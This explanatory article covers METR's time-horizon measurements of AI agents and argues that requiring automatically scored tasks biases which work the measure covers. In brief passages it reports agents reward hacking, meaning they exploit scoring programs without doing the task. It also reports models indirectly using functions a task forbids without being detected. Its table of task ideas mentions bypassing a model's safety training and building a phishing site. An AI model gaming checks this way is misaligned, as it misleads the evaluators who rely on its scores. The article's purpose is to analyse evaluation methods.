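# Bias toward automatically checkable tasks in AI time-horizon measurements

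## How a time horizon is measured

A time horizon measures an AI system's ability in human working time. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, introduced the measure in March 2025, building on a suggestion by the researcher Richard Ngo. It has since kept a public chart of the models it has measured, on which the horizon of the best models doubles every few months.

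METR began in 2023, when its staff left another AI safety nonprofit. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, it has about 30 people and is funded mainly by private philanthropy. It accepts free computing credits, but no money, from the large AI companies whose models it tests. Investors study METR's time-horizon chart for signs that the AI boom is slowing or speeding up, and OpenAI and Anthropic compete over their places on it.

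The points on the chart come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that a program can score. Much paid work has no such program, and it is an open question whether the same trend holds there. Any answer depends on how METR converts a batch of test runs into a number of hours.

### Agents and tasks

A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, METR adds a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and runs the loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the METR page with the current chart, describes the procedure. Staff first try the model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a scaffold that suits it and fix failures unrelated to its ability. They then do six independent runs on each task in a separate, larger test set, with a limit on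 time and on the amount of text the model may process. Afterwards, reviewers check runs that show signs of reward hacking, where an agent gets a high score by exploiting the scoring program without doing the task, and correct the score if necessary.

The measured horizon depends on both the model and its setup. In January 2026, METR moved from its own evaluation software to a widely used open-source framework and compared five models on the same tasks under both. The horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes. Every new value was within the old confidence interval, although o3 and one other model scored significantly better under the old software.

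*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method and uses 170 tasks from three sets. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 of them, which take people from one minute to 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench, a set of difficult research engineering problems in machine learning, all with a fixed length of eight hours. The other 66 are Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), single steps of a developer's work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. METR wrote the SWAA tasks so that it could also measure models from before 2023.

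In one of the shortest tasks, which takes a person three seconds, the agent has to pick out the shell script from four files named run.sh, run.txt, run.py and run.md. In a 56-minute task, the agent gets example data files in JSON, a common text format. It has to infer the rules for converting one layout into another, then write a Python script that does the conversion. In an eight-hour task, the agent gets a working Python program that tests trades against past data. It has to write custom code for a graphics processor, using Nvidia's CUDA system, to try to make the program 30 times faster while keeping all its functions. Kwa and colleagues say the shortest tasks that could stand alone as economically relevant projects take around one hour.

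### Human times

METR measures how long a task takes people by paying human professionals, called baseliners, to attempt it. They work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years of experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can.

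Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 baseline attempts for the original suite, totaling 2,529 hours. Baseliners succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts on the SWAA tasks, but in only 286 of 558 on HCAST and RE-Bench. The human time of a task is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts, so one success in an hour and another in four hours give a human time of two hours. Researchers estimated the time for 21 HCAST tasks that had no baselines.

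The geometric mean leaves out failed attempts, even though a person giving up after six hours is evidence that the task is long. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler reran the calculation with failed attempts included and got horizons 28 to 47% longer.

Baseliners also lack context, the knowledge that an experienced insider uses but that the task description does not contain. METR tested how much this matters on a small set of changes to its own code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would predict. A two-hour task in METR's sense is therefore closer to two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer than for somebody who already knows the project, and an eight-hour horizon does not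 mean that an agent can do an established employee's day of work.

### From scores to a horizon

The method needs a success or failure for every run. Many tasks produce one directly. Others produce a score on a scale, so METR sets a threshold for each of these tasks to represent human performance. For HCAST tasks, the threshold is the target score that the human baseliners also had to reach. For RE-Bench, it is the average score of people who had worked on the problem for seven to nine hours.

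Kwa and colleagues then fit a curve for each agent:

p = σ((log h − log t) · β)

Here p is the predicted probability that the agent succeeds at a task, and t is the human time for that task. The two unknowns are h, the agent's 50% time horizon, and β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability and equals one half when x is zero. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel, so p is 50% for any β.

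A hypothetical agent has a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6. The logarithms are base 2, so each doubling of task length counts as one step.

- A one-hour task, half the horizon, is one step easier. The success rate is σ(0.6), about 65%.
- A two-hour task gives σ(0), which is 50%.
- An eight-hour task, four times the horizon, is two steps harder. The success rate is σ(−1.2), about 23%.

The same curve gives the agent's 80% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds four times out of five. The logistic function reaches 0.8 at x = 1.39, and 1.39 divided by 0.6 is 2.3, so the 80% horizon is 2.3 steps below the 50% horizon, at about 24 minutes, or a fifth as long. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real agents, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. With a steeper curve (β = 1.2), the invented agent would keep its two-hour horizon but succeed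 at 77% of one-hour tasks and only 8% of eight-hour ones.

The curve averages over tasks that can differ greatly even when they are the same length. METR gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon therefore depends on which tasks are in the suite. METR partly allows for this by weighting each task in proportion to one over the square root of the size of its family, so a family of four similar tasks counts as much as two unrelated ones.

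### The published trend

To estimate the trend, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. The first version of their paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), gave a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. The current version gives 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval from 166 to 240. Over that period the horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, which is nearly twelve doublings. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days. o3 lay clearly above the fitted line, and Kwa and colleagues noted that growth in 2024 and early 2025 might be faster than the long-run rate.

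METR replaced those numbers in January 2026 with Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73 HCAST tasks. It also dropped 15 tasks and changed 53, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or an agent could easily game the task. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, the value the old suite gave by then, though the oldest models kept their old measurements. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, and for those released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89.

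METR attributes the change in the trend to new estimates for the models at both ends. Two versions of GPT-4 scored 35% and 57% lower than before, and GPT-5 scored 55% higher. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The old and new confidence intervals overlap, so the drop in doubling time from 165 to 131 days is weak evidence on its own. Still, the doubling time changed by about a fifth even though all the added tasks came from HCAST, a set already in the suite. Switching to a quite different kind of work could change it more.

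Estimates of time horizons have become less certain as the horizons have grown. The first five rows below are from Time Horizon 1.1 as published in January. The last row is the February estimate reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). All of these values are approximate because METR corrected a statistical mistake in its measurements in early March.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
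|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because the suite has too few tasks that the model fails. Locating the point where the fitted curve crosses 50% requires successes on shorter tasks and failures on longer ones. If an agent solves nearly every task, the crossing could lie almost anywhere beyond the longest ones. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concludes that nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact. METR acknowledges in its *february 2026 progress report* (2026) that the tasks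 behind the original calculation mostly took contractors eight hours or less. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR has measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest.

Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its time-horizon chart in May 2026, reached the upper limit of the chart's range. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, a newsletter article from that month, describes the model completing some tasks that take humans roughly 16 hours. Since then the chart has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

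Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026. It adds tasks estimated to take humans far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended tasks, some of which depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, states that some capabilities are still growing exponentially and gives the original plot's doubling time as four months. That is close to the 131 days for models since 2023, but the line METR first published for 2019 to 2025 doubled every seven months.

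### Errors in level and errors in slope

Some measurement errors barely affect the doubling time. If every human time in the suite were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would also be twice as long, and the line on the logarithmic chart would move up without changing slope. Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope of their trend than in any single model's horizon because an unusually easy set of tasks raises the estimates for all models together. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between baseliners would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%.

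An error that depends on task length is more serious, because it changes the slope of the trend line. Kwa and colleagues found one when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems from open-source software projects. Horizons there doubled about every 70 days, against 143 days on METR's own suite for models from 2024. Engineers had estimated the human times for SWE-bench Verified, and their estimates were too low compared with the times METR's contractors needed, especially for the easiest problems. Weak models solve mainly easy problems, so their horizons came out too short and growth looked too fast. ErnestScribbler describes a possible bias of this type in METR's main suite. If stronger baseliners took the harder tasks, the human times for long tasks are too short, and the doubling time could change. The public data are not enough to tell whether this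 happened.

The scale may be uneven. The formula assumes that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and refitted the data for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. In the new fit, difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and rose in a nearly straight line elsewhere. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. By Lee's figures, the best models crossed that flat stretch between March 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes, and December 2024, when o1 had a horizon of 40 minutes. Part of the growth in those years may come from the uneven scale, but the growth since o1 does not.

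The same distinction applies to comparisons between kinds of work. A level gap is the factor by which the time horizon on one kind of work is shorter than on another at a given date. If both horizons double every four months, a level gap of eight is a constant delay of one year. A slope gap is a difference in doubling time, and the delay grows for as long as that difference lasts. METR's original data cannot show either gap between work that a program can check and work that it cannot, because a program produced every score in all three sets.

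## What automatic scoring requires, and what it leaves out

Before an agent attempts a task, somebody has to propose it, write the program that scores it and find a person who can do it. Ideas that fail at any of these steps never enter the suite, so the measured horizon covers only the kinds of work that passed all three. This selection effect could be large even if the scoring programs were flawless. A grading effect is a separate error, in which the program accepts work that a qualified person would reject, or rejects work that they would accept.

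### From an idea to a task

METR used to run a bounty programme for task submissions, which it has paused indefinitely. METR's *Specification*, part of the instructions for that programme, lists what a proposer might settle before building anything. The list includes whether code or a person will score the task, how long scoring by hand would take, what earns points, what a human attempt would cost, and whether somebody has to supervise the agent or play a role. METR's *Desiderata* describes what makes a good task and pairs flawed ideas with better ones, including these five:

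| Original idea | Problem | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Create a video game that humans can play | A person has to score it, which may take a long time | Create a payment processing system that passes automated tests |
| Use digital forensics to answer a yes-or-no question | The agent could guess | Use digital forensics to find a random 10-character string |
| Get around the safety training of the models behind the ChatGPT API | The models could change at any time | Do the same to an open model running locally |
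| Monitor a large company's network and detect an attack | The setup needs many virtual machines | Work out from logs when and how an attack happened |
| Persuade a person playing a crime victim to send Bitcoin | Every run needs a person | Build a phishing site that looks like a real cryptocurrency exchange |

The video game is ordinary software work, and it runs into trouble at almost every step.

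A scoring program needs output it can read. *Think Fast* (2026), which reuses the public part of HCAST, describes agents producing files or values for the scorer to check. Its examples include building a basic web server and answering questions about research papers stored on the machine. A program can read a game's code and confirm that the game starts, but it cannot easily tell whether the controls feel right or the second level is too hard. A program can check more of a payment system's quality, such as whether the balance is correct after a refund.

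Automatic scoring also requires a success criterion that exists before the work begins. An HCAST task consists of instructions, usually between a sentence and a few paragraphs long, some starting materials and a scoring function. A game studio, by contrast, may learn what its game should be only by playing an early version. Lee points out that people in real workplaces sometimes don't know what needs doing, may change their goals during a project, and may disagree afterwards about whether it went well. The person who writes an HCAST task settles these questions in advance, so the agent does not have to.

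METR runs the same task repeatedly, with models released years apart, so it needs an environment it can reset to the same starting state. A task that relied on a game's community of players would not meet this requirement, because nobody could reset the community between runs. METR prefers to run copies of online services on the test machine, because a real website could change or shut down. It also advises against asking an agent to improve its own scaffold, since that would be a different task for each agent.

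Including other people in a task is difficult for the same reason, and it also costs money. A studio would watch people play its game and ask what confused them. METR prefers tasks that need no human involvement, although it would make an exception for an especially good one. It was unlikely to accept persuasion tasks, because it considers persuasion very difficult to evaluate objectively. In the Bitcoin example, the replacement keeps the web design and drops the conversation with the victim, which might account for most of the difficulty of a real fraud.

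Finally, an outsider must be able to finish the task within a time limit. Kwa and colleagues say such tasks usually need much less context than the average task in the middle of a larger project. They confirmed that at least one person could complete each task from its instructions. They discarded five of 71 draft SWAA tasks because more than one baseliner had failed them. METR paid baseliners for up to eight hours per task, which makes longer work harder to include. METR (2026) counted only 14 tasks of eight hours or more in the original suite. A commercial game takes far longer than eight hours to make, so only a small piece of one would fit.

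METR did allow human scoring if it was quick and objective, ideally with a fixed number of points for each part of the task, but no human-scored task reached the original suite. METR also tried to avoid artificial puzzles. It wanted much of the difficulty to come from mundane problems such as broken Python installations and messy data, and it preferred a stubborn bug from somebody's own project to a mathematics olympiad exam.

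### Five differences from real work

Kwa and colleagues list five systematic differences between their tasks and real ones. Only one of them is a consequence of automatic scoring.

Automatic scoring restricts the format of solutions, which tends to make tasks less open-ended and reduces the need for sensible value judgments.

The second difference is that no task involves interacting with other autonomous agents. A program could score such tasks. For example, it can play chess against an agent and record who won, and five of METR's tasks already involve writing code that holds up against an adversary. Human opponents and colleagues are missing mainly because they are expensive and behave differently each time. Persuasion is a partial exception, because METR also says its results are hard to score.

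Lax resource limits have even less to do with scoring. Few HCAST tasks require the agent to use a limited resource carefully, though a program can easily count how much it has used. In one RE-Bench task, the agent has to predict the best settings for training a language model with a given amount of computing power, while its own experiments may use no more than a fiftieth of that amount. A program scores the prediction. In two other tasks, the agent has to work out a hidden function while probing it sparingly, and Kwa and colleagues found these tasks among the hardest for models relative to their length.

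A single mistake has severe consequences in very few tasks, partly because tasks where it does are expensive to baseline. If one wrong command five hours into a task could ruin it, METR would have to pay for many failed human attempts before it could time a successful one. Automatic scoring would still work, and might even be simpler, because the damage would show up in the final state.

The last difference is that the environments are static, meaning they change little unless the agent acts on them. A changing environment can also be scored automatically. For example, a program could check whether the agent spotted an attack on a simulated network that received new traffic every minute. METR objected to the network-monitoring task because it needed a complicated setup. A task that uses logs is easier to set up, but the agent no longer has to notice an attack while it is happening and decide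 whether to interrupt the company's business.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, cites this list in arguing that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. The list shows that the tasks are unrepresentative, but not how much the differences affect agents. METR later rated its tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, which include properties from this list, to estimate that effect. METR could remove four of the five differences and still score by program, or replace every scoring program with a human grader and keep the other four. Comparing automatic with human scoring is therefore not the same as comparing METR's tasks with real work.

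### Checkability, difficulty, length, subject area and context

A task is automatically checkable if code alone can determine, at a reasonable cost, whether the work is acceptable. This property is easy to confuse with others that often accompany it.

A task's difficulty is separate from how easily a program can check it. METR's experiment on changes to its own code included a request to write simple comments across ten Python files. It was the simplest issue for maintainers and took one of them about five minutes, yet none of the three models in the experiment completed it in about 30 runs. Tests that run the code cannot measure the quality of the comments, because comments do not affect what a program does. The hidden-function tasks, by contrast, are hard, but a program can check an answer by comparing it with the true function.

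A task can be scored automatically even if the agent cannot check its own solution. Kwa and colleagues observed that models often had trouble telling whether their solutions were correct without unit tests or answer-checking scripts. A scoring program that the agent never sees does not provide this feedback.

A task's length is also separate from whether it can be scored automatically. The RE-Bench tasks last eight hours and produce a number at the end, while a manager's choice between two job candidates may take ten minutes, and no program can check whether it was right. Many short checkable tasks also don't add up to a long one. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could divide them up.

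Longer tasks are probably harder to score automatically, though. Kwa and colleagues say the success criteria for realistic difficult tasks are often complex enough to require manual grading. If so, requiring automatic scoring excludes a larger share of long work than of short work, and the suite's eight-hour tasks represent eight-hour jobs less well than its ten-minute tasks represent ten-minute jobs. This error would also depend on task length, so it could change the slope of the trend.

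Subject area is a poor substitute for checkability because most subjects include both work that a program can check and work that it can't. In law, a program can check whether an agent found every contract with a certain clause, if a lawyer has already prepared the answers, but not whether the client should sign a contract. METR expects time horizons to differ between software, law and computational biology, but a difference between subjects could come from the training data or the tools. To isolate the effect of checkability, an evaluator would have to compare checkable and uncheckable work within the same subject.

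Context mainly affects how long a task takes. In another issue from the experiment on METR's own code, a plotting step crashed because a folder did not exist. A maintainer fixed it in 5 minutes and a contractor in 81, and a program could check either fix by running the step again. But context can also affect whether a program can check the work, when an insider knows something about what the organisation wants that nobody has written down.

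### Borderline cases

A formal proof is the clearest case of work that is both very hard and checkable. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets software verify each step. By Zvi's account, Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If the report is right, a program could confirm both versions and count their lines. People would still have to check that the formal statement matched the original conjecture and judge whether the proof helped mathematicians understand why the result is true, which a correct 17-million-line proof may not do.

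Speed optimisations can mostly be checked automatically. In one RE-Bench task, the agent has to make a training script run as fast as possible without changing its behaviour, and the score depends on the running time. Running time is easy to measure, but it is harder to verify that the behaviour hasn't changed, because a program can compare behaviour only in the cases somebody thought to test. Rules about method can be even harder to enforce. Another RE-Bench task forbids certain functions, and models sometimes use them indirectly in ways that no automatic check detects, although Kwa and colleagues say this does not meaningfully affect their results.

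An automatic test can confirm that a bug fix works without showing whether it was the best fix to choose. Suppose a customer's report crashes whenever a date is missing. A quick patch skips the bad record, while a thorough repair changes how the whole system stores dates. Both pass a test for the crash. Which one is better depends on whether a release is due tomorrow, how often dates go missing and whether the team plans to replace the system anyway. Kwa and colleagues give this kind of choice as an example of one that depends on context, because a maintainer makes it knowing the organisation's priorities.

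The task author could make the bug fix checkable by asking for the thorough repair and writing tests for every part of the system that uses dates. But then the author, rather than the agent, has decided how thorough the repair should be. Much of the selection effect comes from shifting judgment to the task author in this way, while the subject and even the code stay the same.

Only some parts of a research paper can be checked automatically. A program can rerun the analysis, compare the numbers and check proofs written in a formal language. METR's examples of suitable tasks include replicating a machine learning paper, where someone else has already chosen the question and published a result to aim for. Deciding what to study is much harder to score. Newsroom America gives the choice of a new research direction as an example of work where success is poorly defined or takes a long time to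 confirm. A suite could include every checkable part of a research project and still provide little evidence about whether an agent would choose a project worth doing.

### The same selection in other benchmarks

Each problem in SWE-bench comes with two groups of tests, based on the change that the open-source project accepted. An agent's solution has to make the first group, which previously failed, pass and keep the second group passing. METR applied its method to SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 problems that people have validated. According to Kwa and colleagues, its creators filtered the problems to ensure they were well specified and that a program could check them.

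The problems were unusually tidy even before this filter was applied. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that every SWE-bench problem begins with a clearly filed issue and ends with a cleanly merged change. Vague complaints, abandoned attempts and arguments about what the software should do are excluded before anyone checks the tests. They argue that grading against tests from one accepted solution is fair only if the task description leaves the agent no real choice about how to solve it. In practice, developers also ask agents to design interfaces and choose between architectures. Gorinova and colleagues work for Tessl, a company with a commercial interest in coding agents, but anyone can verify their description of how the SWE-bench problems were chosen.

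Capture-the-flag exercises apply a similar idea to computer security. The organisers hide a string of characters, called a flag, in a vulnerable system, and a contestant proves a break-in by submitting it. Security evaluators often use this format, and HCAST contains such tasks. METR's forensic example works similarly, because its answer is a random 10-character string that an agent is very unlikely to guess. A correct flag is good evidence that the agent got in, but not that it could have chosen a worthwhile target or avoided a defender who was watching.

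AI companies' own measurements can have the same bias. In November 2026, METR published a study of progress at Anthropic that relied partly on the company's index of benchmark results. By that index, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR warned that the index measures tasks that are easy to verify and might overstate the real improvement. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks generally favour clear-cut tasks because evaluators need to judge success mechanically. If so, agreement between several benchmarks is weak evidence about work that can't be checked automatically, because they may all have left out the same things.

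### Why evaluators still use programs

The most obvious reason to score runs automatically is that it saves time, since a program can score each run as soon as it ends. METR estimates that a time-horizon evaluation takes about 1,000 runs. When METR staff and contractors graded changes to METR's own code by hand, maintainers averaged 3.5 minutes per run and contractors averaged 8. At those rates, grading 1,000 runs would take maintainers about 58 hours, or contractors about 133, for every new model. Those changes were small, and the easier ones were generally quicker to grade, so a suite of eight-hour projects would probably take much longer.

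Scoring programs also make it easier to compare models over several years. If METR keeps a task and its scoring program unchanged, a model from 2023 and one from 2026 face the same standard. Human graders might become stricter as they get used to better work, or more lenient as they get tired. Much of the random disagreement between graders averages out over many runs, but a gradual change in their standards would not, and on a chart of progress it would look like a change in the models.

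Even with automatic scoring, METR still needs reviewers to catch reward hacking. They concentrate on suspicious runs and check whether a rule was broken, which is usually easier to agree on than the quality of a piece of work.

Evaluators also want results that do not depend on a grader's opinion. In METR's experiment, graders gave a change 0 if it needed a fundamental rewrite, 0.25 if it needed minor corrections before the team could accept it, 0.75 if the team could accept it despite small flaws and 1 if it was ready as it stood. Scores from different contractors had a correlation of only 50 to 60%, compared with 88 to 91% for different maintainers. Human grading can therefore be quite consistent when the graders know the project well. But such graders are hard to find for more than 200 tasks, especially since METR designed most of those tasks to stand alone, outside any maintained project.

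## Messiness ratings and agent performance

Kwa and colleagues read failed runs and noticed that agents struggled most in environments that looked messy. In one task, the instructions mentioned a local file that explained an unfamiliar programming interface. Even agents that succeeded usually started by guessing the commands and read the file only after an error. In a security exercise, agents had to open a file without knowing its text encoding. The best models tried one encoding after another in Python, and none ran the standard command that identifies the encoding.

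They also sorted 63 failed runs by cause. GPT-4 repeated a failed action in 12 of its 31 failures, compared with 2 of 32 for OpenAI's later model o1. But o1 abandoned the task early or submitted an unchecked answer in 16 of its failures, twice as many as GPT-4. This may be because the tasks o1 failed were harder.

To measure the effect, METR listed 16 properties that it expected to be typical of hard real-world work and to affect how agents perform. Two internal contractors and one researcher then recorded which properties each HCAST and RE-Bench task had. They did not rate the single-step SWAA tasks. A task's messiness score is the number of properties it has, from 0 to 16.

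### The sixteen factors

Four of the factors concern how success is defined and checked. A task gets one point if its scoring is not purely automatic and another if the agent cannot check an answer before submitting it. It gets a point for a "non explicit scoring description" if part of the scoring is hidden and this makes the best course of action uncertain, for example because the agent must trade off two goals without knowing their weights. It gets a point for "implicit generalizability required" if an agent could meet every stated condition and still produce something useless, and the scoring would penalize this. METR's example is a small language model that is accurate enough but takes a minute to produce each token (a word or part of a word).

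Three factors concern mistakes and limits:

- Success depends on using something carefully before it runs out, such as a fixed number of guesses.
- The agent cannot easily return to the starting state.
- An irreversible mistake is fairly likely. The rater imagines a person who knows the field but is only at its 20th percentile of ability. The task gets the point if this person has more than a 20% chance of permanently lowering their best possible score in the first half of the work.

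Another four describe the agent's surroundings. The environment may change in important ways while the agent does nothing. It may contain opponents that exploit weak play. The task may require the agent to coordinate with other agents or services in real time, or to manage several live processes at once. And it may be hard to tell whether the agent caused an effect, for example when it is trying to speed up a computer network that sometimes slows down for unrelated reasons.

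Three more factors depend on where the task came from and what it involves. A task gets a point if it comes from real life, or represents a complete real-world task, and nobody has deliberately cut it down. It gets another if the agent must gather information it could not be expected to know already, and another if an unusual constraint is a major source of the difficulty.

The remaining two factors apply when the agent has to change itself. "Self modification" includes changing its own code or building itself a new tool. "Self improvement" requires a permanent gain across a wide range of tasks.

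### Rating two tasks

The ratings below apply METR's definitions to two examples but are not METR's own. The first example is a hidden-function task like those in METR's suite, where each probe of the function is costly. In the second, a manager asks an analyst to find out why customers have been cancelling and present the reasons to the sales team on Friday.

| Factor | Hidden function | Lost customers |
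|---|---|---|
| Not purely automatic scoring | No: a program checks the answer | Yes: the manager judges it |
| No provided verification | Yes | Yes |
| Non-explicit scoring | No | Yes: speed or thoroughness? |
| Implicit generalizability | No: it is a puzzle | Yes: true reasons may be useless to the sales team |
| Limited resource | Yes: probes are costly | Arguable: a customer may take only one call |
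| Not easily resettable | Yes: used probes are gone | Yes: sent emails stay sent |
| Irreversible mistake | Yes: early probes are easy to waste | Arguable: a clumsy survey could annoy people |
| Dynamic environment | No | No: little changes in a week |
| Difficult counterfactuals | No | No: the analyst's own actions are not in question |
| Opponents exploit weakness | No | No |
| Real-time coordination | No | No: one call at a time is enough |
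| Real-life source | No | Yes |
| Information seeking | Yes | Yes |
| Novel situation | Yes: the limit on probes | No: analysts do this often |
| Self modification | No | No |
| Self improvement | No | No |
| Total | 6 | 7 to 9 |

The totals are close, but the two tasks share only three factors and are messy for different reasons. Four of the hidden-function task's six points come from the scarcity of probes, while four of the analyst's points come from the lack of an agreed test of success.

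The hidden-function task is also fairly messy by this count, even though a program can grade it perfectly. The messiness score therefore measures something broader than whether code can check the work. It leaves out context almost entirely, since no factor covers whether an insider would find the task easier. In a January note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) lists context, poor definition and messiness as separate differences between benchmarks and real work.

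### How much messiness lowers success

The HCAST and RE-Bench tasks have a mean messiness score of 3.2, and none scores above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, depending on the paper. The analyst's week of office work would be among the messiest tasks in the suite or just outside its range.

Messier tasks also tend to be longer, so simply comparing success rates would not separate the effect of messiness from that of length. Kwa and colleagues therefore predicted each task's success rate from its length, using the fitted curves described earlier. They subtracted the prediction from the observed rate and called the difference the excess success rate. If the predicted rate is 60% and agents succeed in 45% of runs, the excess is −0.15.

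They then fitted a straight line to the excess success rates of the HCAST tasks:

excess success = a + b · (messiness score)

The constant a is the line's value at a messiness score of zero. The slope, b, was −0.081, so each extra point of messiness went with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than length alone would predict. R² was 0.251, so messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation in excess success, the part of success that length does not predict. The rest of that variation came from other factors, such as subject matter, errors in the human times or chance.

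The paper describes the slope as a reduction of "roughly 8.1%", which could mean either percentage points or a proportion. For a task with a predicted success rate of 60%, one extra messiness point would lower the rate to 52% if the figure means percentage points, or 55% if it means a proportion. The caption of the relevant plot defines excess success as a simple difference, which supports the percentage-point reading. When comparing models, however, Kwa and colleagues divide that difference by the predicted rate.

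A rough calculation from R² puts the 95% confidence interval for the effect at about 5 to 11 points, assuming that the regression used all 97 HCAST tasks and that they were independent. But the tasks belong to 46 families, and agents' results tend to be similar within a family. Treating each family as one observation widens the interval to about 4 to 12 points. The association is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, although its size is uncertain.

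For the hypothetical agent used earlier, with β = 0.6, doubling a task's length near the 50% point lowers success by about 15 percentage points, so one point of messiness has the same effect as making the task about 45% longer. If this agent had a two-hour horizon on tasks scoring 2, its horizon on tasks scoring 6 would be about 27 minutes. That is a level gap of 4.5 within the range of messiness the suite covers, or a delay of about nine months if both horizons double every four months.

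An experiment by Kwa and colleagues shows that making a task messier does not always make it harder for an agent. The original task was to find, in a collection of local documents, how many tasks the best agent completed "according to the AR report". They made it messier by replacing the folder names with random numbers, giving the files names such as "final", and telling the agent only that one of the documents contained the answer. People took 53 minutes on the messier version instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%.

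The transcripts suggest a reason. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact phrase "AR report", found nothing because the document called it the "ARA report", and guessed. In the version without that phrase, it searched more broadly. Kwa and colleagues ran agents about a hundred times in total, so if they divided the runs evenly, a gap of 16 points could easily be chance. Still, o1's horizon was about 39 minutes, so length alone would have predicted a clear fall in performance, which did not happen.

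### Errors in the estimate

The choice of factors probably makes the effect look too large, because METR picked properties it expected to make tasks harder for the agents of the time. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this selects somewhat against those agents, and that adjustments based on messiness should work less well for models released much earlier or later. The 8-point figure may therefore not apply to the agents of late 2026.

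The raters are another source of error. Kwa and colleagues do not say how often the three agreed or how they settled disagreements. Some definitions, such as the one about an imaginary person at the 20th percentile, leave a lot to judgment. In the office example, two arguable factors moved the total from 7 to 9. Random rating errors would flatten the measured slope. A rater who knew which tasks agents failed at might steepen it by finding more messiness in those tasks.

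The method for separating messiness from length also tends to understate the effect of messiness. Longer tasks are messier, so the curve that predicts success from length already includes some of the harm done by messiness, and subtracting the prediction removes that part. In a simple linear version of the calculation, if the correlation between messiness and the logarithm of length were 0.5, the method would recover only three quarters of the true effect. Fitting length and messiness together would avoid this problem, although the suite has very few short, messy tasks to help separate their effects.

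The prediction from length also has errors. Nguyen and Fithian, in the reanalysis described earlier, found that difficulty for AI systems barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. A curve that assumes a steady rise would predict too much success for the shortest tasks in this range and too little for the longest. Because longer tasks are generally messier, these errors would hide some of the harm from messiness within the range.

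Some of the human times are experts' estimates, which Nguyen and Fithian put at 29% of tasks in the Time Horizon 1.1 suite. If experts underestimated the times for messy tasks in particular, agents would seem to do unusually badly on those tasks for their estimated length, and part of the apparent effect of messiness would be an effect of length.

These errors push the estimate in different directions, and the published figures don't show which is larger. The agents of 2023 to 2025 probably did worse on the suite's messier tasks, by roughly 8 points per factor.

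### Progress on the messier half

To test whether agents also improve more slowly on messy tasks, besides succeeding at them less often, Kwa and colleagues split the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks into a less messy and a messier group, and also by length. On tasks of less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025. They found no evidence that progress on the messier group was much slower or had plateaued.

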